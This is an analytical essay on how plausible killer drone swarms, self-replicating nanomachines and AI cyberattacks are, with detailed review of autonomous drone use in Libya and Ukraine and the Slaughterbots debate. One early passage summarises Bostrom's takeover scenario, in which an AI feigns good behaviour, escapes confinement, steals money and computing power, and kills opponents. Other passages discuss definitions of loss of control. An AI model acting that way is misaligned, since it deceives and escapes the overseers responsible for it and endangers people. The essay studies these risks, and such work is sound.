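# Killer drone swarms, self-replicating nanomachines and AI cyberattacks on a state: how plausible are the scenarios?

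## What are the three scenarios, and how can an event that has never happened be judged?

People discussing what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do, or help people do, often raise three catastrophes, none of which has happened. In the first, swarms of small drones hunt and kill people in large numbers. In the second, microscopic machines copy themselves without limit. In the third, a cyberattack run largely by AI shuts down the services a country depends on.

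In the drone scenario, someone releases thousands of small, cheap drones over a city or sends them after a list of people. Each drone carries a camera and explosives and is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, its onboard software selects and attacks targets without further human action. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, takes a similar definition from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and warns against reading too much into the word "autonomous". In robotics it means something close to the target-seeking mechanism of a torpedo and doesn't imply will or self-awareness. The drones form a swarm only if they coordinate with one another, so a thousand drones flown independently by separate pilots would not count.

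The nanomachine scenario depends on a replicator, which is a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from materials around it, as bacteria do. The imagined machine would be about as small as a bacterium but hardier, and it would feed on ordinary living matter. Its numbers would keep doubling until the copies had consumed the living world, an outcome known as grey goo.

In the cyberattack scenario, AI agents do most of the hacking of a country's critical infrastructure, the services a society cannot go without for long, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human input between them. Hospital records and payments run largely on ordinary computers. Power and water also depend on operational technology, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as programmable devices that sense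 or change something in the physical world. NIST finds such devices in every kind of critical infrastructure. One common type is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that opens valves, runs pumps or switches breakers. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) has entries for dams, energy, food, healthcare, nuclear sites, transport and water, which suggests how much an attacker might reach.

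### How the stories came together

People have grouped such dangers together since at least 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) named genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as the technologies that might end the human species. He did not include cyberattacks. He had worked on computer networks for much of the previous 25 years, and thought that runaway self-copying on a network could at worst knock out a machine, a network or a network service.

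Joy grouped his three technologies because each could produce things that copy themselves, so one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that they would let individuals or small groups kill on a mass scale, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities.

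Some of Joy's claims have not held up. People build today's attack drones in factories and workshops, so his argument from replication does not apply to them. His low limit on the harm from network attacks holds only where the network controls nothing physical, which is not the case when an attacker can reach a PLC. He also wrote that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, hypothetical nanoscale machines that build objects by placing molecules one at a time, was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not happened by 2020. Joy had doubted nanotechnology for most of the 1990s, after physicists persuaded him that it might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. That was progress on one component, which is far short of a machine that can build a copy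 of itself.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined hacking, nanotechnology and hunting robots in a single scenario, in which an AI far more capable than any human takes over. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes the takeover in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, and its abilities increase sharply. Third, it prepares in secret, feigning good behaviour and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans who might oppose it.

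The AI in Bostrom's plot hacks mainly during the secret phase, to escape confinement and to steal money and computing power, though Bostrom also lists hijacking infrastructure and military robots among the uses of hacking. For the open attack it uses nanotechnology. Bostrom imagines nanofactories appearing all over the globe at once and producing either a chemical weapon or "target-seeking mosquito-like robots". Those robots are the closest thing in the plot to a killer drone swarm, but they depend on the nanotechnology. The more familiar picture of drones built from existing technology comes from the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*.

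Bostrom called the details unknowable and meant them only as illustration. He argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human could think of, so a human's plan shows the least it could do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for AI threats, argues similarly. It describes a takeover in which AI agents research new weapons, and says that this particular story "seems quite unlikely" but that such a capable system could probably devise something more sophisticated. One of its examples is an attack with nanomachines.

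Some invented figures show how far this reasoning goes. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The whole story then has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now suppose there are ten independent stories, each with only a 5% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. So the general danger can be substantial even if each story is unlikely. But takeover stories are far from independent, because nearly all of them need an AI that turns against the people responsible for it and can outmatch everyone else. If that step fails, all of those stories fail together.

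*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions that common step, the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

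### Who, or what, does the harm

None of the three scenarios strictly requires an AI that seizes power. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes that grey goo and killer robots, if they ever appear, could be made without a superintelligence, and argues that people working with less capable machines are the more pressing danger. The assumption is a large one for grey goo, but it separates two kinds of harm that Bostrom's plot leaves out or blends: misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, and loss of control, in which an AI system does harm by acting against the wishes of those responsible for it.

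The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, placing cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Confusing misuse with loss of control has led senior defence officials to dismiss the dangers of autonomous weapons because their experts did not expect the "Skynet thing", according to a complaint by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and three co-authors that Weber quotes. Skynet is the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Whether software will rebel has no bearing on whether a government or a militia could use drones to kill a great many people.

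Researchers disagree about where loss of control begins. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared published definitions and found them too varied to yield a common one. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower bar, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment in a way nobody foresaw and engineers shut it down an hour later, the incident meets only the lower standard. Whether loss of control has already happened can therefore depend on the definition used.

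### Five tests

Nobody can work out the chance of grey goo by counting past cases. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a sceptical review of Bostrom's book, concludes that without precedents or stable assumptions there is "no basis for assigning probabilities" to his outcomes. That is a fair warning against precise numbers, but it does not put the subject beyond evidence. An event without precedent still consists of steps, and people can examine many of the steps separately. Five questions cover most of what matters:

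1. **Does physics allow it?** If a scenario needs more energy than its surroundings supply, or a chemical reaction that cannot occur, no amount of intelligence will rescue it.
2. **Do the parts exist?** Either someone has built and demonstrated each component, or some of them exist only on paper.
3. **Can anyone scale it up?** Killing one person with a drone does not establish that anyone could kill a hundred thousand that way.
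4. **Is there an actor with the means and a motive?** The actor might be a state, a small group, one person or an AI system.
5. **Can defenders respond in time?** They may block the attack, limit the damage or repair it before the worst effects arrive.

The atomic bomb is a good test case because before 1945 it too was a catastrophe that had never happened. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Physics allowed it, and Rutherford knew that atoms held a great deal of energy, but he doubted it because nobody had a practical way to release that energy. Physicists found one within six years. Experiments in Berlin in December 1938 led to the discovery that a uranium nucleus can split, and in early 1939 physicists found that each split frees neutrons, which can split other nuclei.

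Albert Einstein then wrote to President Roosevelt that August. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to Joy, quotes the letter's call for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action". Even then, Einstein thought the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to be delivered by ship.

The next doubt concerned scale. A uranium bomb needs a rare form of the metal, and Edward Teller later recalled the physicist Niels Bohr saying that nobody could separate enough of it without turning the whole country into a factory. Bohr was right about the difficulty. The work succeeded because the United States, a rich country at war, was willing to pay for enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State. The original motive was fear that Hitler might get the bomb first. As Joy points out, the work continued after Germany surrendered, probably because it had gathered momentum, so a weapon can be finished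 after the original motive for building it has gone. Japan had no effective defence in August 1945, when Hiroshima and Nagasaki were bombed only three days apart. Diplomacy was also too slow. A plan for international control reached the United Nations in 1946 and failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The same project also produced a catastrophe scenario that failed the first test, so nobody had to study motives or defences to rule it out. An early calculation by Teller raised the fear that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation cut the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and Teller said he was later able to dismiss the idea entirely.

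All this looks easier in hindsight than it was. Someone who carefully applied the five questions to the bomb in 1935 would have correctly found that a crucial part was missing, but four years later that finding would have been out of date. When an expert says that something cannot be done, the reason may be that a law of nature forbids it or that nobody yet knows how, and only the second reason can stop being true. Joy feared that this could happen with little warning. He thought the last step to the bomb was large and hard, but that a breakthrough in self-replication might come suddenly. Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* reports that people have compared his essay to Einstein's letter. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the essay, because Einstein wrote after the key discovery, while Joy wrote before anyone had built an assembler or shown how to.

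### Three meanings of "plausible"

People who call a scenario plausible may mean that it is possible, feasible soon, or likely. A scenario is possible if physics allows it. It is feasible soon if the parts also exist or nearly exist and someone could scale them up within a stated number of years. It is likely only if a capable actor would also choose to do it and defenders would fail to stop it. The atomic bomb was possible in 1933, although nobody knew how to make one. It became feasible during the Second World War. Whether anyone would use it depended on decisions in Washington and the course of the fighting, which could not be predicted from physics.

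Readers can easily confuse these meanings of "plausible". Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Those futures exclude one another, so they cannot all be more likely than not. Here the word means that the evidence does not rule any of them out, which is a sensible claim about AI progress but a much weaker one than many readers will take it to be.

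Much of the argument over the three catastrophes confuses feasibility with likelihood. Bostrom's scenario describes what a superintelligence could do if one existed. A critic who replies that mosquito-like robots from nanofactories are far-fetched is talking about likelihood, so they can both be right. Joy moved within a few paragraphs from reporting that molecular electronics was practical to predicting that assemblers were quite likely. The defence officials Russell complained about made a different mistake when they treated the low likelihood of one scenario as an answer to whether another was feasible.

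Whether a danger deserves attention depends on how much people stand to lose as well as on how likely it is. Joy reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb, was concerned enough about the first test to arrange for a possible evacuation of the southwest of New Mexico.

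## How close are today's drones to hunting people on their own?

Software can already do each task a hunting drone would need to do, and on a few reported flights it has done most of them together. One of those flights killed three civilians in July 2026. But nobody has publicly shown a large group of drones that coordinate with one another, find people and attack them without a human approving the targets.

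The job has six stages, and machines have got further with some than with others.

| Stage | What machines do in late 2026 | What a human still does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Fly a set route, in some cases with no radio link, by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground | Chooses the destination |
| Searching | Scan a limited area for certain types of object | Sets the area and the limits |
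| Recognising a target | Sort what the camera sees into categories, with errors in unfamiliar surroundings | Picks the categories and usually checks the result |
| Deciding to attack | Choose a target without approval in tests and in a few reported strikes | Approves the target in most known combat use |
| Steering to impact | Follow a marked target, even a moving one, over the last few hundred metres | Marks the target |
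| Coordinating | Hold formation and attack together, mostly in tests | Supervises the group and often assigns the targets |

A drone is an autonomous weapon if it decides on its own to attack a target. A drone may fly itself to a town and steer itself into a moving truck, but if a person picked out that truck, the drone has only terminal guidance, software that steers it through the last part of its flight. Companies and journalists often call both kinds of attack "autonomous", so their counts of autonomous strikes may include strikes on targets that people chose.

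Machines have been deciding when to attack for decades in one narrow case, the targeting of air-defence radars. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area until it finds something to hit. It can wait up to nine hours for a radar's signal and then dives on the source. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reproduces an article in which the journalist James Vincent points out that a definition of "killer robot" loose enough to include the Harpy would also include a land mine. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent that a child walking down the street would not be carrying a powerful radar. A drone that finds its targets by camera lacks that safeguard against attacking civilians.

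### The Libya report

In 2021 several publications reported that drones might have hunted people without human control for the first time. Their source was the final report of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, sent to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). In an offensive that began near Tripoli in March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. According to the panel, the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator.

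That does not establish that a machine chose its victims. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys and troops. A drone that can work without a link may still have had one when it struck, and a person can fly a Kargu-2 by hand. The government side was also firing howitzers and rockets in the same offensive, so a death there may not have come from a drone. Vincent took the panel's mention of "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but the phrase comes straight after a reference to their air-defence systems and seems to describe those.

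Kallenborn thought the passage "heavily implies" that AI had identified targets in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was" used autonomously. Witnesses could not have told, because, as Kallenborn noted, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is controlling it. An investigator would need the drone's software or records, or an admission from the people who launched it.

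### Drones in the Ukraine war

The war in Ukraine has supplied both kinds of evidence, though most of the AI on drones there only provides terminal guidance. Early versions were unreliable. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes combat footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last minute. Both armies struggled with such software into early 2025, and meanwhile used more drones that a pilot controls through a long fibre-optic cable.

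The software has since become much more useful. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She put the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70–80%, up from 10–20%. Ten hits would then take about 13 or 14 drones on average, instead of 50 to 100. These figures are rough, and she also calls the gain "three- or four-fold", which fits only if the old rate was near 20%.

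Software can steer a drone to its target over a short distance, which Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts at the final 100 to 1,000 metres. Armies want this terminal guidance mainly because jamming can cut a pilot's radio link just before impact. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI improved particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets, but that the systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. According to the war-reporting site Trench Art, Ukraine's small explosive quadcopters were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

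The Russian V2U appears to go further. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". If so, the software handles searching, recognising and deciding as well as steering. But this claim comes from Russia's enemy and covers only what the drone can do. As with the Kargu-2, it is unclear how often the people launching the drone let the software choose the target.

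Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials think no human picked the final target in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also recovered an unencrypted minicomputer. It held images of the terrain, which could keep a drone on course, and code that showed what kinds of object the software would recognise and attack.

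A human had still done much of the targeting. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) explains that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was reportedly meant to pick out propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Bondar told reporters that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

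The lack of antennas is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, and the code is good evidence of what the software was looking for. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and Nvidia confirmed the model of its minicomputer from photographs. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Even by the Ukrainian account, the software was searching for an object at a place a person had chosen.

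A Ukrainian test in 2024 came closer to hunting people. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays an account that drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with orders to attack whatever they found. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

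If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, this is a clearer case than anything known from Libya, because someone on the side that launched the drones says software chose the victims. But Kokhanovskyy sells this technology, nobody watched the attack, and people worked out its results afterwards from what lay on the ground. The attack was also a one-off. Ukraine bans its drones from making the final choice of a human target, though officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. One academic inferred from the episode that keeping humans involved must have worked better militarily.

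Russia and Ukraine are still experimenting with autonomous drones. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing AI in Russian-occupied Crimea that selects targets by itself. As of late August, there were no reports of deaths from those tests. In routine use, a person normally still decides, according to Ukrainian soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), an October report on drones that can find, follow and destroy a target.

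### Demonstrations in Sweden and the United States

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), published in September, describes a Swedish test from January. A small drone from the arms company BAE Systems flew over a snowy test range, using onboard software from Scaleout Systems. The software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and sent the drone to bomb it.

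Before the drone made that choice, people had drawn the map it relied on, set the limits of the mission and pressed the button to start it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that a pilot stood by throughout but never had to step in. The radio link stayed up for the whole exercise. The test therefore showed software taking a drone from search to attack in a single flight, but not how the drone would have performed after losing contact. One success on a range, against a large vehicle in snow, is also little evidence of how often the same software would be right in a town. BAE's press release about the event did not mention the hit.

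In Maryland, the drone software company Auterion has demonstrated almost the reverse, with a human choosing the target and software managing several drones at once. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) gives a Ukrainian version of an August 2026 article by Katrina Manson, who watched the demonstration on a farm. Five small quadcopters rose from a cornfield and formed a V, with a British tank at the far end of the field as their target. On a screen showing the lead drone's view, the operator marked five points on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button.

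Each drone then locked on to its own patch of the image, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives, so the tank survived, though one of the drones caught fire. A person had chosen both the target and the point each drone would hit, so this was terminal guidance for five drones at once rather than the kind of killer swarm people talk about around such events.

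Auterion had carried out a live version earlier in the year, when its drones used real explosives in a coordinated attack on three inflatable tanks at a National Guard base in Florida. The attack was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for which officials have selected 27 participants. In its trials, the software may find and attack a target, but a human commander confirms the choice. After the June round, a Pentagon official told Manson that no single company could yet do everything the department wanted, so the department planned to combine the work of several. The official said it was still difficult to fit enough computing power for AI on a combat drone. Someone at another competing company said it was also still difficult to get the radio links between drones to work.

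In combat in Ukraine, drones with Auterion's technology fly singly, unlike in the company's demonstrations. Meier says they have made 6,000 autonomous strikes there, and that AI helped to identify the target in hundreds of them. Ukraine's armed forces would not comment on the numbers. Meier says that for now a human commander always checks a target that AI has found before letting the drone strike, but that the technology could already find and strike targets without a commander's check.

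### How large are the swarms?

Some of the larger figures for swarms in 2026 come from an August report by *The Times* of London, relayed for the Russian state outlet Vesti by Карпенко (2026) in *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием*. According to the report, at least six European defence companies had successfully tested systems that let one person control 18 drones at once, and American contractors had demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100. The Pentagon was working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500, but this was still a plan that no one had flown. Manson's article, from the same month, says that Auterion had controlled two swarms of 11 drones each.

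These figures measure different things. The number of drones one person can supervise mostly affects how many operators are needed, which at 18 drones each would be 56 for a force of 1,000. We can learn little from it about whether the drones coordinate. A hundred drones on one network might share what they see and divide up the targets, or they might follow a hundred routes planned beforehand. Drones that coordinate are much harder to build, because each must keep adjusting to what the others have found or hit and to which of them have crashed.

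The groups reported in combat are far smaller. Russia has flown the V2U in groups of two to about six. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, has described V2U strikes that suggest the drones may work together to some extent. Ukrainian military intelligence has not addressed whether they do. The six or so drones that flew together over Zaporizhzhia were not transmitting, so they could not have been coordinating by radio at the time. They may just have had the same instructions.

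Russia launched its drones at Zaporizhzhia in large waves, which may frighten people on the ground as much as a true swarm would. Numbers alone can also overwhelm defenders. But as evidence of technological progress, a mass attack by drones that don't coordinate with one another shows mainly that the attacker can build and launch a lot of drones.

### Telling friend from foe

In the June round of Swarm Forge, one test required drones to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Software on some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups that were outside the permitted area. The human commanders refused. A Pentagon official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to spot white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

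Mistakes like this are hard to eliminate because such software recognizes things by their appearance, which doesn't reliably show whether they belong to the enemy. A tank has a distinctive shape, but a pickup may carry a gun crew or a family, and a soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the ICRC explained that an autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a "target profile", an approximation of a type of target. Kallenborn warned in the same year that software might mistake a child for a soldier, citing a study in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a vision system's output. He called it an open question how often such errors would happen in real use. Vision software has improved since 2021, but the case of the pickups suggests that it can still fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

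Armies can work around the problem to protect their own soldiers. Commanders know roughly where their troops are, so they can keep them out of an area before launching, or require a person to approve each target when the two sides are close together. In 2021 the ICRC found that militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against certain kinds of military object, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. The militaries chose these limits themselves and could drop them.

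The difficulty of telling friend from foe holds back a careful army far more than it would an attacker willing to massacre civilians. If an attacker has no troops in a city and doesn't care who dies there, his software only has to find people, which is much easier than working out whose side they are on. The maker of the Kargu-2 was already advertising a drone that could respond to a "vehicle, person etc." by the time of the Libya report, and Kokhanovskyy's ten drones reportedly treated everything in front of them as a target.

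Sending drones after a list of named people would be harder than either. The software would have to recognize each person from the air, probably in a crowd and from a poor angle, and there is no report of software doing this in any of these strikes or tests.

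## Could drone swarms kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction?

For an attacker willing to kill at random, the harder problem is scale. A country that makes drones by the million could probably kill thousands of civilians, as many as the worst chemical attacks have killed, if it got enough drones close to a city. Judging by the war in Ukraine, it would need roughly a million drones or more to kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody has shown a way to bring that many to their victims at once. The usual definition of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) covers only nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it excludes drones, though some authors extend the term to anything that can kill on the same scale.

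### The argument behind *Slaughterbots*

The short film *Slaughterbots* brought the idea of drones as WMD to a wide public in November 2017. Stuart Russell made it with professional filmmakers and money from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants such weapons banned, and it premiered at a UN meeting in Geneva. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that recognises its victims and kills them with an explosive charge. He claims that $25 million worth could wipe out half a city, according to an article by Zachary Kallenborn for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In the other storyline, unknown attackers use the drones against the US Congress and against students in several countries. Russell (2022) recalls that many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real, and that the Russian ambassador told him angrily that such weapons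 could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

Russell's argument is about numbers. A thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them, but an autonomous weapon needs no human attention after launch. A few people could therefore send out as many as they could buy, and the death toll would depend mainly on money:

deaths ≈ (money ÷ cost of one drone) × average deaths per drone launched

The computer security researcher Weaver (2017) estimated in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* that such drones would cost about $200 each to make in large numbers. At that price, $25 million would buy 125,000 of them. If every drone killed someone, that would be enough to kill half of a city of 250,000 people, as the salesman claims. If only one in ten did, the death toll would be 12,500.

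Russell also thinks that a drone war could escalate more easily than a nuclear one, because drone attacks could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand "with no identifiable calamitous threshold being crossed", whereas any use of a nuclear weapon clearly crosses one. An attacker could also program a swarm to kill only members of one ethnic or religious group.

### Scharre's four objections

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, agreed that the technology existed. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called the film "very much science fiction". He argued that its plot works only if governments mass-produce tiny killer drones as WMD, no defence works against them, governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists can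 launch large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes him calling these assumptions "questionable, at best". Russell wrote a reply with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, much of which appears in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018).

Russell and his co-authors pointed out that an American company was already making large numbers of the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people. They also cited a 2016 US test in which 103 unarmed drones flew as one group. This was weak support for the film because, as they acknowledged, the Switchblade needed a radio link to an operator.

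There is now much stronger evidence that drones can be produced in large numbers. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*, reports that Russia used more than 10,000 on one day in October. Russia makes these drones to fight a war, and a human pilots most of the small ones. No government is known to be mass-producing autonomous micro-drones to massacre civilians, so Scharre's doubt about what governments would want to build still stands, but his doubt about whether they could build enough is now much weaker. Russell once told Breaking Defense that prototypes were already feasible and that mass production was the barrier.

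Scharre called the film's claim that nobody could defend against the drones a "farce" and said chicken wire would stop them. Russell and his co-authors answered with the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940–41. The British had every reason to find a defence, yet after nine months their countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. Ukraine has done far better, bringing down about 82% of the long-range drones that Russia launched in November 2026, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). But those drones are much bigger than the ones in the film, and jamming, long the most important defence in Ukraine, can't stop a drone by cutting its radio link if it doesn't use one. The film was therefore wrong to suggest that no defence works, but these examples don't show whether any defence could protect everyone in a city.

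Whether governments can keep these weapons from terrorists depends partly on which drones count as such weapons. Scharre had conceded that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, so his objection covered only military-grade ones. Russell and his co-authors expected mass-produced killer drones to cost less than AK-47s. They noted that the Islamic State group's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion would probably have bought millions of them, if the black market had any to sell. Later events also lend the film some support. Russell points out that the Kargu-2 reached Libya while the country was under a complete UN arms embargo. Its users there fought for a UN-backed government rather than a terrorist group, but its arrival shows that an embargo can fail to keep such drones out of a war.

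Scharre's last objection has held up best. Russell and his co-authors argued that only states have had enough people to attack with thousands of weapons at once, and that autonomy would remove this limit. Scharre's reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), predicted that armed groups would launch larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with true swarms. But he thought these attacks were unlikely to reach the scale of a WMD. He attributed the disagreement as much to politics and institutions as to engineering.

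He was thinking of an attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria a few weeks earlier. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down seven and jammed the other six, according to *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?* (Safi, 2019). No non-state group is known to have sent thousands of drones in one attack since. In a February statement from the Future of Life Institute (2026), Tegmark warned again that autonomous weapons would give such groups cheap means of "assassination and mass destruction".

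### Kallenborn's case for the label

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) agrees with Russell, but classes only "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms" as weapons of mass destruction. He excludes drones that people coordinate, whether during the flight or by planning the routes beforehand, and calls those "drones en masse".

Existing definitions of WMD gave Kallenborn little help. An earlier review had found 20 in use within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, which offers no way to decide whether a new type belongs on the list. Others go by the number of deaths, and would count the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001 as WMD. Kallenborn instead identified two features that set WMD apart, and he thinks these swarms share both. The harm can grow past any death toll chosen as a threshold, and the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.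 As a swarm grows, people can no longer control each drone, so they have to leave the choice of targets to software that isn't good enough to make it.

His evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge comes partly from Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. He writes that the larger group could certainly cause mass casualties if every drone had a bomb. But drones in light shows normally follow routes that a computer has planned in advance, so by his own definition they are drones en masse rather than a swarm. An air force can also exceed any threshold by adding bombers. Russell's point is that an autonomous swarm would need very few people, and this is what makes it new.

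Swarms could be both selective, as Russell fears, and indiscriminate, as claimed, because software might sort people by some crude feature of their appearance and still miss that a soldier is surrendering. But being indiscriminate is not enough to make a weapon a WMD. Land mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, and hardly anyone calls them WMDs.

Labelling these swarms WMD would bring them under the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which restrict where states may put WMD but don't define the term. Kallenborn also cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63% if Syria used chemical weapons on its own people. If the public came to see swarms as it sees chemical weapons, governments might hesitate to use them, which is a reason to adopt the label as policy whatever the likely death toll.

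### Choussat's claim, and what limits an attack

Kallenborn expects swarms to be good at killing undefended people but poor at deterring an enemy state, because so many defences are possible. Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks they could deter even a superpower. Choussat (2026) argues that a weapon for indiscriminate killing needs no scientific breakthrough, because drones can already find their way around buildings and follow people. The remaining task is to fit the navigation, sensors and computing onto something small and cheap. He believes ethics and a lack of military interest hold such weapons back more than any basic engineering problem.

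In places Choussat is more cautious. He calls the technology "already—or very nearly—ready", and says a cheap drone that can search a building will be possible within years if it isn't already. Drones that can do this today typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ten thousand drones would cost $10 million at $1,000 each, but $300 million at $30,000 each, which only a state or a very rich organisation could afford. Choussat expects the price to fall because a disposable drone doesn't need to return or report what it found. His argument is reasonable, but nobody has publicly shown large numbers of cheap drones searching buildings, and even the Pentagon still has trouble fitting the necessary computing power on board.

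Batteries also limit the drones' range. By Choussat's figures, a very small drone can fly for about half an hour, and a larger one carrying explosives for about 15 minutes. At 60 kilometres an hour, the larger drone could travel 15 kilometres in a straight line, or less if it had to search on the way. Choussat thinks attackers could extend this range, but they would still have to bring thousands of drones near the city first, which takes vehicles, money and people. Even if the drones were autonomous and didn't each need a pilot, attackers would have to store, move and prepare them all.

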